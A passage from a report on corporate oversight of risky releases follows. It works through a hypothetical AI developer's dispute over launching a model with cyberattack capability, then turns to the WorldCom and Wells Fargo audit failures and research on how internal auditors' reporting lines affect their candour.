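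The committee allows the release to the 40 firms and hires an outside team. Everyone else has to wait until the directors have seen the results from the team and the repeated test, on day 22 at the earliest.

**Day 10, Wednesday.** A tester finds that someone left an administrator's password in a file on the simulated network, and that the model used it in two of its seven successes. The corrected score is 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent. Under Standard 11.4, an auditor who finds a significant error in a final report must promptly send a correction to everyone who received the original. The safety head does the same that afternoon, although it weakens her case. The directors keep their decision because 20 per cent still meets the threshold.

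**Day 22, Monday.** The outside team has found two gaps in the filters, and Brightwater's engineers have fixed both. The final version scores 4 out of 25. The safety head recommends a general release, and the committee agrees. The chief executive still thinks the delay wasted $22 million, and nobody can prove him wrong, because nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the same gaps.

### Three tests for a pause

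Brightwater's procedure worked partly because the company could afford it. In a Fortune commentary, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that boards check in advance who has the authority to pause a release, whether the company has the money to sustain the pause, and what happens to people who bypass the rules.

Sharma wants companies to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes, and who can override it. The company should record who overrode a pause, and why, before the release, so that a chief executive can't release the model first and explain later.

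The guidance to Standard 11.5 has a similar list for accepted risks. It includes the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and the date. If Brightwater's committee had sided with the chief executive on day 8, the record might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Customers could use the model to break into company networks |
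| Reason for concern | The model succeeded in 7 of 25 attempts, and no outsider has attacked the filters |
| Reasons for going ahead | The sample is small, and a competitor sells a similar model |
| Who accepted the risk | The chief executive asked for the override; two named directors voted for it and one against |
| Date | Day 8, three days before release |
| When to reconsider | On day 25, or at once if anyone uses the model in a real break-in |
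| Dissent | The safety head's own statement, unedited |

The last two rows go beyond the guidance. Setting a date to reconsider the decision is important because a company can treat a well-documented worry as one it has dealt with. Sahoo and colleagues call this "ethics laundering". Brightwater's head of safety assurance could review these records every year. If the committee overrode the safety head in all six disputes, she should ask whether the thresholds have any effect.

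Before the board approves a launch, Sharma would have the finance chief estimate how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, forecasts and employees' pay, including which computing bills would continue and what the company would owe its customers. At $2 million a day, such a delay would postpone $180 million of Brightwater's sales. If Brightwater needed that money to pay for computing, its directors could hardly vote freely on day 8. It would be better for them to learn this months earlier, while the company can still raise more cash or promise customers a less definite date.

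Sharma describes the 90 days as a stress test rather than a standard. It is a severe test for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a 90-day pause would take up about four-fifths of it, compared with a tenth for the 11 days in Brightwater's dispute.

Sharma recommends responding to bypasses with prompt escalation to the responsible board committee, a plan to correct the problem, and clear consequences. Suppose that on day 6 Brightwater's product chief gives five large customers a "preview" of the model despite the hold. The safety head tells the committee that day, and the company withdraws the preview. Engineers then change the release system so that it requires the committee chair's approval, and the product chief loses that year's bonus. The board should set the penalty before anyone breaks the rule, because it will be tempted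 to forgive an executive whose preview went well.

### If nobody has agreed on a threshold

Without the 20 per cent threshold, the safety head could still go to the committee, because the chief executive refused her request. But Standard 11.5 would help her less, since it applies when a risk exceeds the organisation's appetite or tolerance, and Brightwater would not have defined either. The Institute of Internal Auditors' earlier *Standard 2600*, which took effect in 2017, left more to the auditor's judgement, because it applied when the risk "may be unacceptable to the organization". Brightwater's charter should use similar wording for dangers that nobody foresaw.

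The harder problem would come on day 8, when the directors would have to set the highest acceptable danger score already knowing that the model had scored 28 per cent and was forecast to bring in $22 million. The chief executive could suggest a threshold of 30 per cent and the safety head one of 10, and each would suspect the other of working backwards from the score. The committee could ask an outside expert to propose a threshold without telling them the score. That would be much better than bargaining, though the expert would have only a few days to decide.

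### If the directors can't judge the evidence

Suppose that Brightwater has its threshold, but the committee consists of a retired banker, a lawyer and a former ambassador. They receive the same joint statement and can't tell whether 25 attempts are enough or whether stopping 46 of 50 requests is good. They will probably believe whoever sounds more confident, and the chief executive has had more practice at persuading directors.

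The directors may also compromise by delaying the release by five days, but this could be the worst choice. If the retest takes until day 22, a release on day 16 would cost the company $10 million and still come before the result they were waiting for.

The committee should have an expert adviser under contract, with secure access arranged, before any dispute begins. If it starts looking on day 2, finding an expert, checking for conflicts of interest and arranging access could easily take longer than the ten days available, even if it has a budget for advisers.

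### If the chief executive controls the board

Suppose instead that the chief executive holds 60 per cent of the votes. The joint statement is accurate and the directors understand it. On day 8 they vote to delay the release. On day 9 the chief executive replaces two of them, and on day 10 the new committee lifts the hold.

A veto wouldn't protect the safety head here either, because the new committee could dismiss her. Brightwater could forbid changes to the committee during a hold, but a controlling shareholder can often change the company's rules as well. Outsiders would also find it hard to see what was happening. UNB reported that the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, which can delay releases, declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed one.

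Only someone outside the company could reliably stop such a release. AI developers disagree about how much power outsiders should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed an outside evaluator that could not block a deployment, while Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

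### If the board sides with the chief executive

The directors may hear everything, understand it and still approve the release, and they may be right. Under NASA's handbook, staff who disagree with a decision can either fully support it anyway or raise a Formal Dissent. A dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency, and managers who overrule a dissent must explain why. At Brightwater, the safety head should get a written explanation too, and the committee should keep her dissent with its decision.

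She then has to decide whether to stay. If she does, she can watch for the harm she predicted and bring the committee new evidence. If she resigns, the directors will know she was serious, but she will lose her access to the model and they will choose her successor. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent her from telling anyone why she left. The committee should interview her before she goes, without the chief executive present.

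She may also consider telling the authorities. Schuett notes that employees who see misconduct are often torn between their values and their loyalty, and fear retaliation. Standard 11.3 limits auditors' freedom to go outside the organisation. Unless the law says otherwise, they must seek any required advice from lawyers or senior managers before releasing final results externally. The safety head should hire her own lawyer, since the general counsel works for the company.

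Her legal protection depends on what she reports and to whom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to federal authorities. It might cover her if Brightwater were listed and had told investors that it never releases a model above its thresholds. It probably wouldn't if the company had made no such promise and she simply thought the model was too dangerous. Even if a law protects her, she should disclose only the technical details the authorities need, because a description of how to get around the filters would help the attackers she is worried about.

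## What happened at WorldCom and Wells Fargo

Everyone in Brightwater's dispute over its model tells the truth, but in two real scandals, people inside the company hid the facts or played them down. WorldCom's head of internal audit had a weak reporting line to the audit committee and used it to expose a fraud. The chief auditor at Wells Fargo had a much stronger reporting line, but the bank's regulator accused him of failing to raise the alarm.

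### Two superiors on paper

WorldCom was a telephone and internet company that its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had built through scores of acquisitions. Cynthia Cooper had run its small internal audit department since the 1990s. By March 1999 the organisation chart showed her department reporting to both the audit committee and an executive, who from February 2000 was Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer. The committee approved her charter and yearly plan, so on paper WorldCom had dual reporting.

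In practice Cooper worked for Sullivan. The bankruptcy court later appointed Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, to examine how executives had run the company. Thornburgh (2003), in *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner*, found that Sullivan and Ebbers controlled the audit department's budget, staffing, pay and bonuses. Sullivan also appears to have decided whether Cooper would speak at a given committee meeting, and the directors may not have known this. If the audit plan changed during the year, the directors heard about it afterwards, if at all.

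The committee's charter called for a private session with Cooper every year. The minutes, which her department wrote, record none between 1999 and March 2002. Some sessions probably took place, but Cooper and the committee members agreed that she had raised no problems in them before March 2002. Thornburgh thought it highly unlikely that she could have raised problems there without a bad reaction from Sullivan or Ebbers.

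### Why the auditors stayed away from the accounts

Until 2002, Cooper's team mostly did operational audits of areas such as sales commissions and customer credits. Ebbers had needed persuading that the company should have internal auditors, and the team tried to win him over by saving money. When Cooper planned the year's work, she treated an area as low-risk if auditing it was unlikely to cut costs or find extra revenue.

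The internal auditors left the accounts to Arthur Andersen, the external auditor, partly to avoid doing the same work twice. One employee told the three new directors who investigated the fraud for WorldCom's board that the team also did not want to seem to be digging in Sullivan's "backyard" (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*). Andersen did not rely on internal audit's work, and WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to the computerised general ledger, the company's central accounting record.

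The department was also understaffed, with one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies. In autumn 2000 Ebbers told the auditors to compile a monthly report on customer orders, which had nothing to do with auditing. The report took up most of their time for at least six months. The audit committee doesn't seem to have learned how this had disrupted the audit plan until March 2002.

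Many people in the accounting departments knew or suspected that something was wrong. Some saw no point in taking complaints about Sullivan to internal audit because they had read on the company's internal website that it reported to him. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that any employee had raised concerns about the accounts with the auditors before April 2002. Cooper's reporting line therefore reduced both her independence and the information she received.

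### How the fraud worked

WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. These "line costs" were its largest expense, and accounting rules required WorldCom to deduct them from profit straight away. Sullivan had his staff record some of them as assets instead, as if the company had bought equipment.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on line costs in one quarter. Recorded properly, the spending lowers that quarter's profit by $100 million. If the accountants record it as an asset that will last ten years, they deduct only $2.5 million a quarter, and the quarter's profit looks $97.5 million higher.

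In WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)*, which it gave the SEC in July 2002, the company listed five such transfers:

| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2001 | $771 million |
| Second quarter of 2001 | $610 million |
| Third quarter of 2001 | $743 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2001 | $931 million |
| First quarter of 2002 | $797 million |
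| Total | $3,852 million |

Cooper's team came close to finding them in late 2001, during an audit of capital spending (spending on long-lived assets). Sullivan had written to David Myers, the controller, that he did not want a "comprehensive" audit of it. Earlier, in July, when the team began a separate review of line costs, Myers had told the employee in charge of system security to keep the auditors out of the accounts that held headquarters' adjustments.

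In December the auditors nevertheless received a chart that put $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate". By comparison, the department that ran WorldCom's entire network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, an audit manager, asked what the corporate projects were, but investigators never found out what he was told. Someone then revised the chart. In the final report, corporate spending was $174 million, with a footnote excluding "line costs or Corporate accruals".

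If the auditors had pursued Smith's question in December, they might have prevented the last two transfers, worth $1.728 billion together.

### Four weeks in 2002

In March 2002 Cooper's team concluded that WorldCom's wireless business had set aside too little money for unpaid bills. She raised this with Andersen, and Sullivan screamed at her for persisting. Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, supported her. Ebbers resigned on 29 April, and KPMG replaced Andersen on 16 May. Late that month, Cooper brought forward a second audit of capital spending and widened it to include the accounting. Witnesses gave different reasons for her decision, none of which fully satisfied Thornburgh.

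On 29 May an employee who reported on capital spending explained a gap in the figures with a term the auditors hadn't heard, "prepaid capacity". The amount was about $800 million a quarter. Myers emailed Cooper on 4 June to ask what there was to audit. Gene Morse, one of Cooper's managers, got access to the computerised journal and quickly found the entries, because they were enormous round numbers.

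On 11 June Sullivan asked Cooper to put the audit off until the third quarter, and then to look only at the second quarter's figures. He said management had some things to "clean up" first. She carried on, and the next day she and Smith contacted Bobbitt.

They met Bobbitt and Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge of the audit, on 13 June. Cooper wanted to tell the full committee, which was meeting the next day, but Bobbitt and Malone thought that was premature because her team was still in the middle of its audit.

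On Monday 17 June, Cooper and Smith went from office to office asking for the documents behind the entries. Betty Vinson, an accountant, had made one of the entries but didn't know what it was for. Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. Myers admitted he had no support for the entries and said he wasn't going to create any.

On 20 June, Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait until the end of the week before telling the committee. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that afternoon. Sullivan argued that WorldCom should not deduct the cost of unused lines until the lines brought in revenue. Some of the directors who weren't accountants found this reasonable, and some thought KPMG didn't understand the industry. Malone still disagreed, and the committee gave Sullivan until 24 June to make his case in writing. By the end of the meeting on the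 24th, both accounting firms had rejected it.

The board fired Sullivan on 25 June, and Myers resigned. The company told the SEC and then the public the same day. It filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, the largest American bankruptcy up to then. Investigators eventually found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries from 1999 to 2002. WorldCom added at least a dozen people to its internal audit staff and expanded their work to include financial audits. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, described earlier.

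### What the line to the committee contributed

The audit committee began helping Cooper late, but it then helped her a great deal. She could talk to someone who didn't work for Sullivan. Bobbitt put her in touch with Malone, encouraged her to continue, and refused to give Sullivan more time. Sullivan had planned to write off the false assets in the second quarter, among billions of dollars of other charges, and the committee could stop him. The public announcement came 13 days after Cooper first contacted Bobbitt.

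Before that, nearly everything depended on the auditors. The committee hadn't asked for the second audit and spent only three to five hours a year in meetings. *First Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2002) credited the discovery to the auditors' "personal diligence". They were also lucky that Ebbers had gone, that a new accounting firm had no past opinions to defend, and that Myers told the truth when they asked him for documents. If he had produced a plausible contract, the argument might have lasted for months.

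A stronger committee might have made some of this luck unnecessary. If Cooper had needed its approval to postpone an audit, its members would have noticed that line costs were in the plan every year and were always dropped first, and they could have asked why. It is less certain that they would have recognised a false entry.

The six days between the committee's regular meeting on 14 June and its special meeting on 20 June did little harm, because most of the false figures had been public for months. An AI developer could have only six days left before a release.

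### Wells Fargo's chief auditor

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set its branch employees demanding sales targets, and many met them by cheating. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Two Ex-Wells Fargo Auditors Reach Settlement With Bank Regulator* (2025), the OCC's investigation found that employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' authorisation, made transfers without their consent, and lied to them. The scandal became national news in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties.

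David Julian, Wells Fargo's chief auditor, had access to the board's audit committee. The OCC's 2014 standards for large banks called for this access to be unrestricted. In January 2020 the OCC nevertheless brought charges against Julian, his colleague Paul McLinko and three other former executives. An administrative law judge heard the case against the two auditors and in December 2022 recommended penalties. The judge's decision on Julian alone, OFIA's *Recommended Decision* (2022), is 494 pages long.

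The Acting Comptroller, Michael Hsu, upheld the main findings on 14 January 2025. He fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million, but did not impose the banking ban the judge had recommended for Julian. According to Banking Dive, the OCC accused Julian of failing to plan and manage audits that would detect and document the misconduct, and of failing to escalate it adequately.

A reporting line to the board helps an auditor escalate a problem, but the auditor has to find it first. At Wells Fargo, for example, auditors could have looked for fake accounts by calling the customers listed on 500 new, never-used accounts and asking whether they had wanted them. If the audit plan includes no such test, the chief auditor can attend every private session with the board and honestly have nothing to report.

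Directors could not rely on the bank's second line either. Claudia Russ Anderson was the risk officer for the division that ran the branches. The OCC (2025) found that she failed to credibly challenge the bonus scheme and repeatedly downplayed the misconduct. It also found that she gave its examiners false, incomplete or misleading information in 2015.

Julian defends himself in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, saying that he made a 2018 statement "with the benefit of hindsight". He also says that the bank kept paying him during about a year of leave because its leaders saw him as part of the solution. By his account, Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019, decided to have him retire.

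The point about hindsight deserves some weight, because a pattern that looks obvious after a scandal may have looked like scattered complaints at the time. It is less convincing for the later years, when an auditor could have known without hindsight that the subject was worth an audit. The Los Angeles Times reported on the bank's sales pressure in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank over unauthorised accounts in May 2015.

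Both men appealed to a federal court. On 25 April 2025, before the court ruled, the OCC (2025) announced that Julian would pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000, about 1.4 and 3.3 per cent of their original fines. Both men also accepted personal cease-and-desist orders, but neither admitted wrongdoing, according to Texas Ally's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive*. Russ Anderson was still fighting a $10 million fine in court.

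The OCC had changed leadership in February 2025, and the smaller fines may reflect new priorities, doubts about the case or a wish to avoid the appeal. A judge and an Acting Comptroller had found the auditors at fault after a long hearing, but because of the settlement, the appeals court will not rule on those findings.

### Why two scandals prove little

WorldCom and Wells Fargo are famous because things went badly wrong. When a chief audit executive raises a problem in a private session and the company fixes it quickly, nobody writes a lengthy decision about it. The two cases therefore can't show how often dual reporting works. Surveys of auditors are a better source on how often executives pressure them.

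The effect of the reporting lines is also hard to isolate. WorldCom had a domineering chief executive, a passive board, a poor external auditor and too few internal auditors. A better reporting line for Cooper alone might have made little difference.

The comparison with AI is also limited because the worst danger from a new model may be one that nobody has noticed. At both companies, many people already knew about the wrongdoing, and auditors could have confirmed it by checking the ledger or asking customers.

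### Warning signs for directors

Beresford and colleagues found no obvious warnings about the accounting in the papers given to WorldCom's directors. But the directors could have learned a lot about the state of internal audit, often by asking a simple question. The table lists signs from the two cases, with invented equivalents at an AI developer.

| Sign | In the two cases | At an AI developer |
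|---|---|---|
| **Restricted scope** | WorldCom's auditors kept postponing their review of line costs. Wells Fargo's chief auditor, the OCC found, failed to plan audits that would detect the sales misconduct. | The team plans ten days of cyberattack tests and stops after two, for the third release in a row. |
| **Borrowed staff** | Ebbers had WorldCom's auditors compile his monthly report on orders. | Testers spend a month preparing product demonstrations. |
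| **Late or partial access** | The audit charter promised "unrestricted access", but few of WorldCom's auditors could fully use the ledger. | Testers receive the final model the night before its release. |
| **Softened findings** | A figure of $2.3 billion became $174 million and a footnote. | "Succeeded in 7 of 25 attempts" reaches the board as "showed limited ability". |
| **Nothing but good news** | Andersen's 2001 report to WorldCom's committee marked every process green. | Every model gets a "low" rating for every danger. |
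| **Old problems** | In 2000, WorldCom's auditors reported weaknesses in the system for customers' unpaid bills that dated from 1997. | The same gap in a filter appears in four quarterly reports, with no date for fixing it. |
| **Edited slides** | Sullivan persuaded a colleague to remove a breakdown of capital spending from a slide for the board. | The product chief chooses which test results the directors see. |
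| **Nothing raised in private** | Cooper brought the committee no problems before March 2002. | The safety head has "nothing to report" in a year when a third of her team resigned. |
| **No complaints from staff** | No WorldCom employee took an accounting concern to internal audit before April 2002. | No engineer has brought the safety head a worry all year. |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, as can a worrying answer in a private session. For example, a test may end early because the model has already failed it. If the cyberattack tests ended after two days, directors can ask who stopped them and whether the testers wanted to continue.

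Softened findings are the hardest to spot, because directors normally see only the final version. At WorldCom, Sullivan and sometimes Ebbers received drafts of the audit reports, and the auditors negotiated the wording with the managers concerned. The committee usually got a summary. Once a quarter, a Brightwater director could ask for the first draft of one test report and compare it with the version the board received. Many changes will be improvements, since the people who built a model can correct real mistakes. The director should look for numbers replaced by adjectives and results moved to footnotes.

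Results can also be suspiciously steady. WorldCom reported line costs of about 42 per cent of revenue quarter after quarter, in a turbulent market, and the lack of change reassured Andersen. Suppose four Brightwater models in a row score exactly 4 out of 25 on the test of computer break-ins, just below the 20 per cent threshold. Even if every model's true success rate were 16 per cent, the chance of getting exactly that score all four times would be about 0.2 per cent. The committee should ask how many times the team ran each test and which run it reported.

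## What studies find about reporting lines and candour

Researchers have studied how often executives pressure auditors and whether auditors speak more freely when they report to directors. They have surveyed auditors, given them made-up cases to judge, and compared companies' records. The results are mixed, and some conflict with the IIA's advice.

### How common is pressure on auditors?

In 2015 Larry Rittenberg, a retired accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, surveyed about 500 North American chief audit executives for the IIA's research foundation. Nearly 55 per cent said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, according to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. Some 49 per cent said they had been told to stay out of a high-risk area. The Journal of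 Accountancy reports that 32 per cent had been asked to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

The two researchers also held a focus group and 23 interviews. In slides about the study, Miller describes an audit head who ignored an executive, took an issue to the board, and then lost access to key executive meetings. In another case, before the audit head could present the results, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his own version of events, which swayed the conclusion. One chief executive refused to meet the audit head, on a lawyer's advice, to avoid direct knowledge of the problem.

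The 55 per cent includes audit heads who came under pressure once in a 25-year career as well as those who face it every month. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. Some of the executives were presumably right, since auditors do make mistakes and managers who spot them will ask for corrections.

Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure*, as summarised by the magazine CFO, draws on a much larger survey from the same year, which covered more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries. Of these, 23 per cent said they had been ordered to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid, and 11 per cent preferred not to answer. The share is probably lower than in North America because this survey included junior staff, who seldom argue with executives.

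Among the chief audit executives who reported pressure, 87 per cent named the chief executive, the finance chief or the head of operations as a source, while only 18 per cent named the board or its audit committee. A reporting line to the board therefore does not guarantee protection from pressure.

The survey also asked auditors who had resisted pressure what happened to them afterwards.

| Consequence | Share of those who resisted |
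|---|---|
| Exclusion from meetings | 33% |
| Lost opportunities | 18% |
| Budget cuts | 4% |
| Demotion | 1% |
| Pay cut | 1% |

Charters concentrate on dismissal, pay and budgets, but by far the most common reprisal was being left out of meetings. The table probably understates the worst outcomes, because an auditor who lost her job and left the profession would not have received the survey. Brightwater's committee chair should still ask which meetings the safety head no longer attends when checking on her after a warning.

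A reporting line to the board also does little to protect junior staff. Of the staff auditors who reported pressure, 44 per cent said it came mainly from inside the audit department. Rittenberg thinks much of this was ordinary supervision of inexperienced staff, but a head of AI safety could also pressure her testers, who have no line to the board.

These totals combine auditors with strong and weak reporting lines, so they can't show whether answering to directors reduces the pressure. Miller lists a weak audit committee and a weak relationship with its chair among the things that worsen it. This is an experienced auditor's reading of the interviews and may well be right, but it isn't based on a comparison of the two groups.

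### Experiments on who hears the bad news

In a typical experiment, researchers give auditors a description of an invented company and randomly vary one detail between two groups, such as whether the auditor reports to the audit committee or to management. If the groups judge the same facts differently, that detail is the likely cause. The drawback is that participants face no real consequences for their answers, such as losing a bonus.

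Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested 172 experienced internal auditors. Those who reported to the audit committee rated the risk of fraud lower than those who reported to management. They also saw more personal danger in telling the committee that the risk was high.

According to the article, quoted in Ege (2013), the auditors feared "'over-reaction' by the audit committee and reprisals from management". If the chief audit executive at the refrigerator manufacturer mentions an odd sales entry to the directors, they may hire lawyers and alert the external auditor, even though the controller might have explained it within the hour. She can avoid this by calling the risk "moderate", which also spares her from embarrassing colleagues she still has to work with if the entry turns out to be innocent.

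The experiment shows that the two groups differed, but it is less clear which was nearer the truth. The auditors who reported to management might have exaggerated a little because they had nothing to lose by it. Norman and colleagues' survey evidence on perceived threats makes it more likely that the other auditors toned down their assessments.

Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson (2015) found nearly the opposite in *The effects of internal audit report type and reporting relationship on internal auditors' risk judgments*. Practising internal auditors judged a case in which the chief audit executive reported mainly to either management or the chair of the audit committee. Those given the audit committee version rated the risk of control failures higher. They also rated the risk of fraud higher, but that difference was only marginally significant. Norman and colleagues also measured judgements of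 fraud risk, so this result is weak evidence against theirs.

The two experiments may not conflict as much as they seem to. One changed who heard the assessment, and the other changed whom the head of the department mainly reported to. An auditor might be afraid of alarming the directors and still feel safer because the head of her department reports to them. No experiment described here separates these two effects.

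Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, studied the common practice of putting promising employees in internal audit for a few years before promoting them into management. These auditors may be examining their future superiors. The researchers gave 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry a case about a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed.

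When internal audit was a career in itself, the auditors' risk assessments did not differ significantly by reporting line. When it was a route into management, auditors who reported to management took a view of the risks closer to management's than those who reported to the committee did. This is the best experimental support for a line to the board. Unexpectedly, though, the auditors' final recommendations were more favourable to the investment, as management wanted, when they went to the committee than when they went to management.

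The sample was small for a study with four versions of the case, leaving about 20 people in each group. A comparison of two groups of 20 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about nine-tenths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Most effects of this kind are smaller. The study found no significant difference among career auditors, but it could easily have missed a real one.

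Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, ran a similar experiment in the United States and India, in which auditors reported to either the finance chief or the committee chair. Auditors who were expected to move into management judged fraud and control risks much as career auditors did, whichever superior they had. This casts some doubt on Hoos and colleagues' result, though the two experiments used different cases and asked auditors to make different judgements.

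Giving directors more power over auditors may make the auditors less objective. Rose, Rose and Norman tested this in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, where 74 internal auditors had to decide how far to resist managers who wanted to record revenue aggressively. According to Hoos and colleagues' summary of the results, auditors were less objective when they expected to move into senior management, and also when their audit committee had more power.

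This is in tension with Ege's reading of Norman and colleagues. Ege suggests that a reporting line to the committee causes trouble when auditors lack protection from reprisals, and that the committee could protect them by controlling the audit head's appointment and pay. But Rose and colleagues varied the board's control over promotions into senior management, which reward auditors for pleasing people. Power to block a dismissal works differently, because the auditor keeps her job whether or not the directors like her findings. Brightwater's charter gives its committee this power, and the committee would be wise to avoid control over promotions.

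*Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) found that internal auditors were less likely to classify a deficiency as a material weakness, the most serious category, when it was a poor "tone at the top" than when it was a flaw in a particular process. This may be because a poor tone is harder to prove. A head of AI safety would likewise find it harder to tell directors that the chief executive doesn't take the tests seriously than to tell them that a filter has a gap.

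### Trusting a report is different from getting an honest one

People outside the audit department tend to have more confidence in internal audit and in the company's disclosures when the department reports to the board. In *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*, James surveyed bank lending officers, who thought an in-house audit department gave less protection against fraudulent financial statements if it reported to senior management than if it reported only to the audit committee. In *The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions*, 84 MBA students standing in for small investors found a company's disclosures more credible when the chief audit executive reported to both the audit committee and the chief executive than when she reported only to the finance chief.

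Neither group could know what the auditors had left out. If Norman and colleagues are right, a new reporting line to the board could make the reports milder and their readers more trusting. Brightwater's directors would then be worse informed than before.

Listeners may ignore even a frank warning, which researchers call the "deaf effect". *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* tested in an experiment whether people take an auditor's risk warning more seriously when top management backs the auditor. The backing made no significant difference overall. Top management's support is perhaps less useful to a head of AI safety than clear evidence and an agreed rule about what the directors do with it.

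### What company records show

Many studies use experiments because companies publish little about their internal auditors. Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker (2025), in *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships*, reviewed 77 studies of internal audit and risk management from 2004 to 2024. Only six relied on archival data, while 65 used experiments, surveys, interviews or a mixture of methods. They found it still unclear how internal auditors should best work with managers and the board.

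The IIA has one of the few large datasets, drawn from a survey that lets chief audit executives compare their departments with others. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) used it to study 617 companies from 2000 to 2009. The study gave each company one point for each of six features: above-median experience, professional certification and training among its auditors, an above-average audit budget for its industry, a functional reporting line to the audit committee, and not using internal audit as a training ground for managers.

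Ege then searched government enforcement cases and settled shareholder lawsuits for credible allegations of deliberate wrongdoing by senior executives, such as fraud or bribery, and found them in 9.9 per cent of the company-years. After allowing for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor, companies whose internal audit was one standard deviation better than average were about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have such a case, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

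When Ege separated competence from objectivity, only competence made a difference. The objectivity score depended mostly on the reporting line and the size of the budget, so this result seems to be evidence against the importance of reporting lines. Consistent with this, companies hired more experienced and better qualified auditors after a scandal, but their objectivity scores changed no more than those of similar companies without a scandal.

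There are two reasons not to conclude that reporting lines are useless. First, Ege shows that the share of companies with a functional reporting line to the audit committee rose from 51 per cent in 2000 to 80 per cent in 2002 and stayed above 90 per cent from 2004, so in most years there were very few companies without one to compare. Second, the survey recorded only whether the line existed. WorldCom could have counted as independent by that measure, even though its finance chief controlled the internal auditors' bonuses.

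Company data have other limits. A fraud that nobody discovered counts as good behaviour. More than half the companies answered the survey only once, so Ege could seldom track changes within a company. Most importantly, good auditors and honest executives may both result from a company being well run.

Objectivity might also seem not to matter where internal auditors lack competence. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) found that internal auditors monitored financial reporting effectively only when they were both competent and independent.

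A made-up example shows how this could fit with Ege's result. Suppose misconduct occurs at 10 per cent of companies, but at 6 per cent of those whose auditors are both competent and independent. Suppose also that half of companies have competent auditors, nine-tenths have independent ones, and the two traits are unrelated.

| Companies with | Rate of misconduct | Rate without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
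| Competent auditors | 6.4% | 10% | 3.6 points |
| Independent auditors | 8% | 10% | 2 points |

Both qualities are equally necessary here, but competence looks nearly twice as important because independence is so common. The effect of independence would also be much harder to detect. Only 140 of 1,400 company-years would lack independence, and those would include 14 cases of misconduct instead of the 11 or so expected at the lower rate, a difference that could easily be chance.

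The company data provide fairly good evidence that skilled auditors help, but little evidence either way about the reporting line. The experiments provide more direct evidence about the line's effect, but their results conflict. Neither kind of research gives much reason to rely on a reporting line unless the auditors are also skilled or protected.

### Nobody has isolated the private session

None of these studies tests whether auditors say more when executives leave the room. The experimenters changed who received the report, who the auditors' superior was, or how much power the board had. Ege recorded functional reporting, which may not include regular private meetings.

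The New York Stock Exchange's rule on separate meetings isn't much help in judging whether private sessions work either, because it took effect alongside many other reforms and a researcher couldn't separate their effects. Comparing the number of sessions at different companies would be misleading, because a committee may hold more of them when something has gone wrong, which would make private sessions look harmful.

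A fairly simple experiment could test whether the chief executive's presence affects candour. Researchers could ask experienced testers to brief a mock safety committee on a model with one ambiguous result, with the chief executive present for only half of them, and score how clearly each tester described the result. They would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Finding 128 suitable testers would be difficult, but auditors could take part in a version about accounts.

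Norman and colleagues' work suggests that such an experiment might find less fear of reprisals when the chief executive is out of the room, at least if the directors keep confidences. The chief executive's absence would not reduce the fear that the directors themselves will overreact.

### How much of this applies to safety heads?

The internal auditors in these studies had a recognised profession to fall back on. A safety head has less behind her.

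| Support | Chief audit executive | Safety head |
|---|---|---|
| Professional body | The IIA | No real equivalent, though researchers know one another's work |
| Qualifications | Recognised certificates, held by 61 per cent of the auditors in Ege's sample | Usually a record in research, engineering or policy |
| Written standards | Detailed rules on what to tell the board | The company's own safety policy, and the EU's Code of Practice if the company signed it |
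| Outside review | At least every five years under the IIA's standards | Whatever the developer or the law arranges |
| Other employers | Large organisations in almost every industry | A few developers, outside evaluators, governments and universities |

AI safety has no separate profession, which probably makes the reporting line more important. A safety head who came from the research department may hope to go back and run part of it, which puts her in a similar position to an auditor on her way into management. In Hoos and colleagues' experiment, it was these auditors whose risk assessments moved towards management's view when they reported to management. Chacko's result is a reason to expect a smaller effect, or none.

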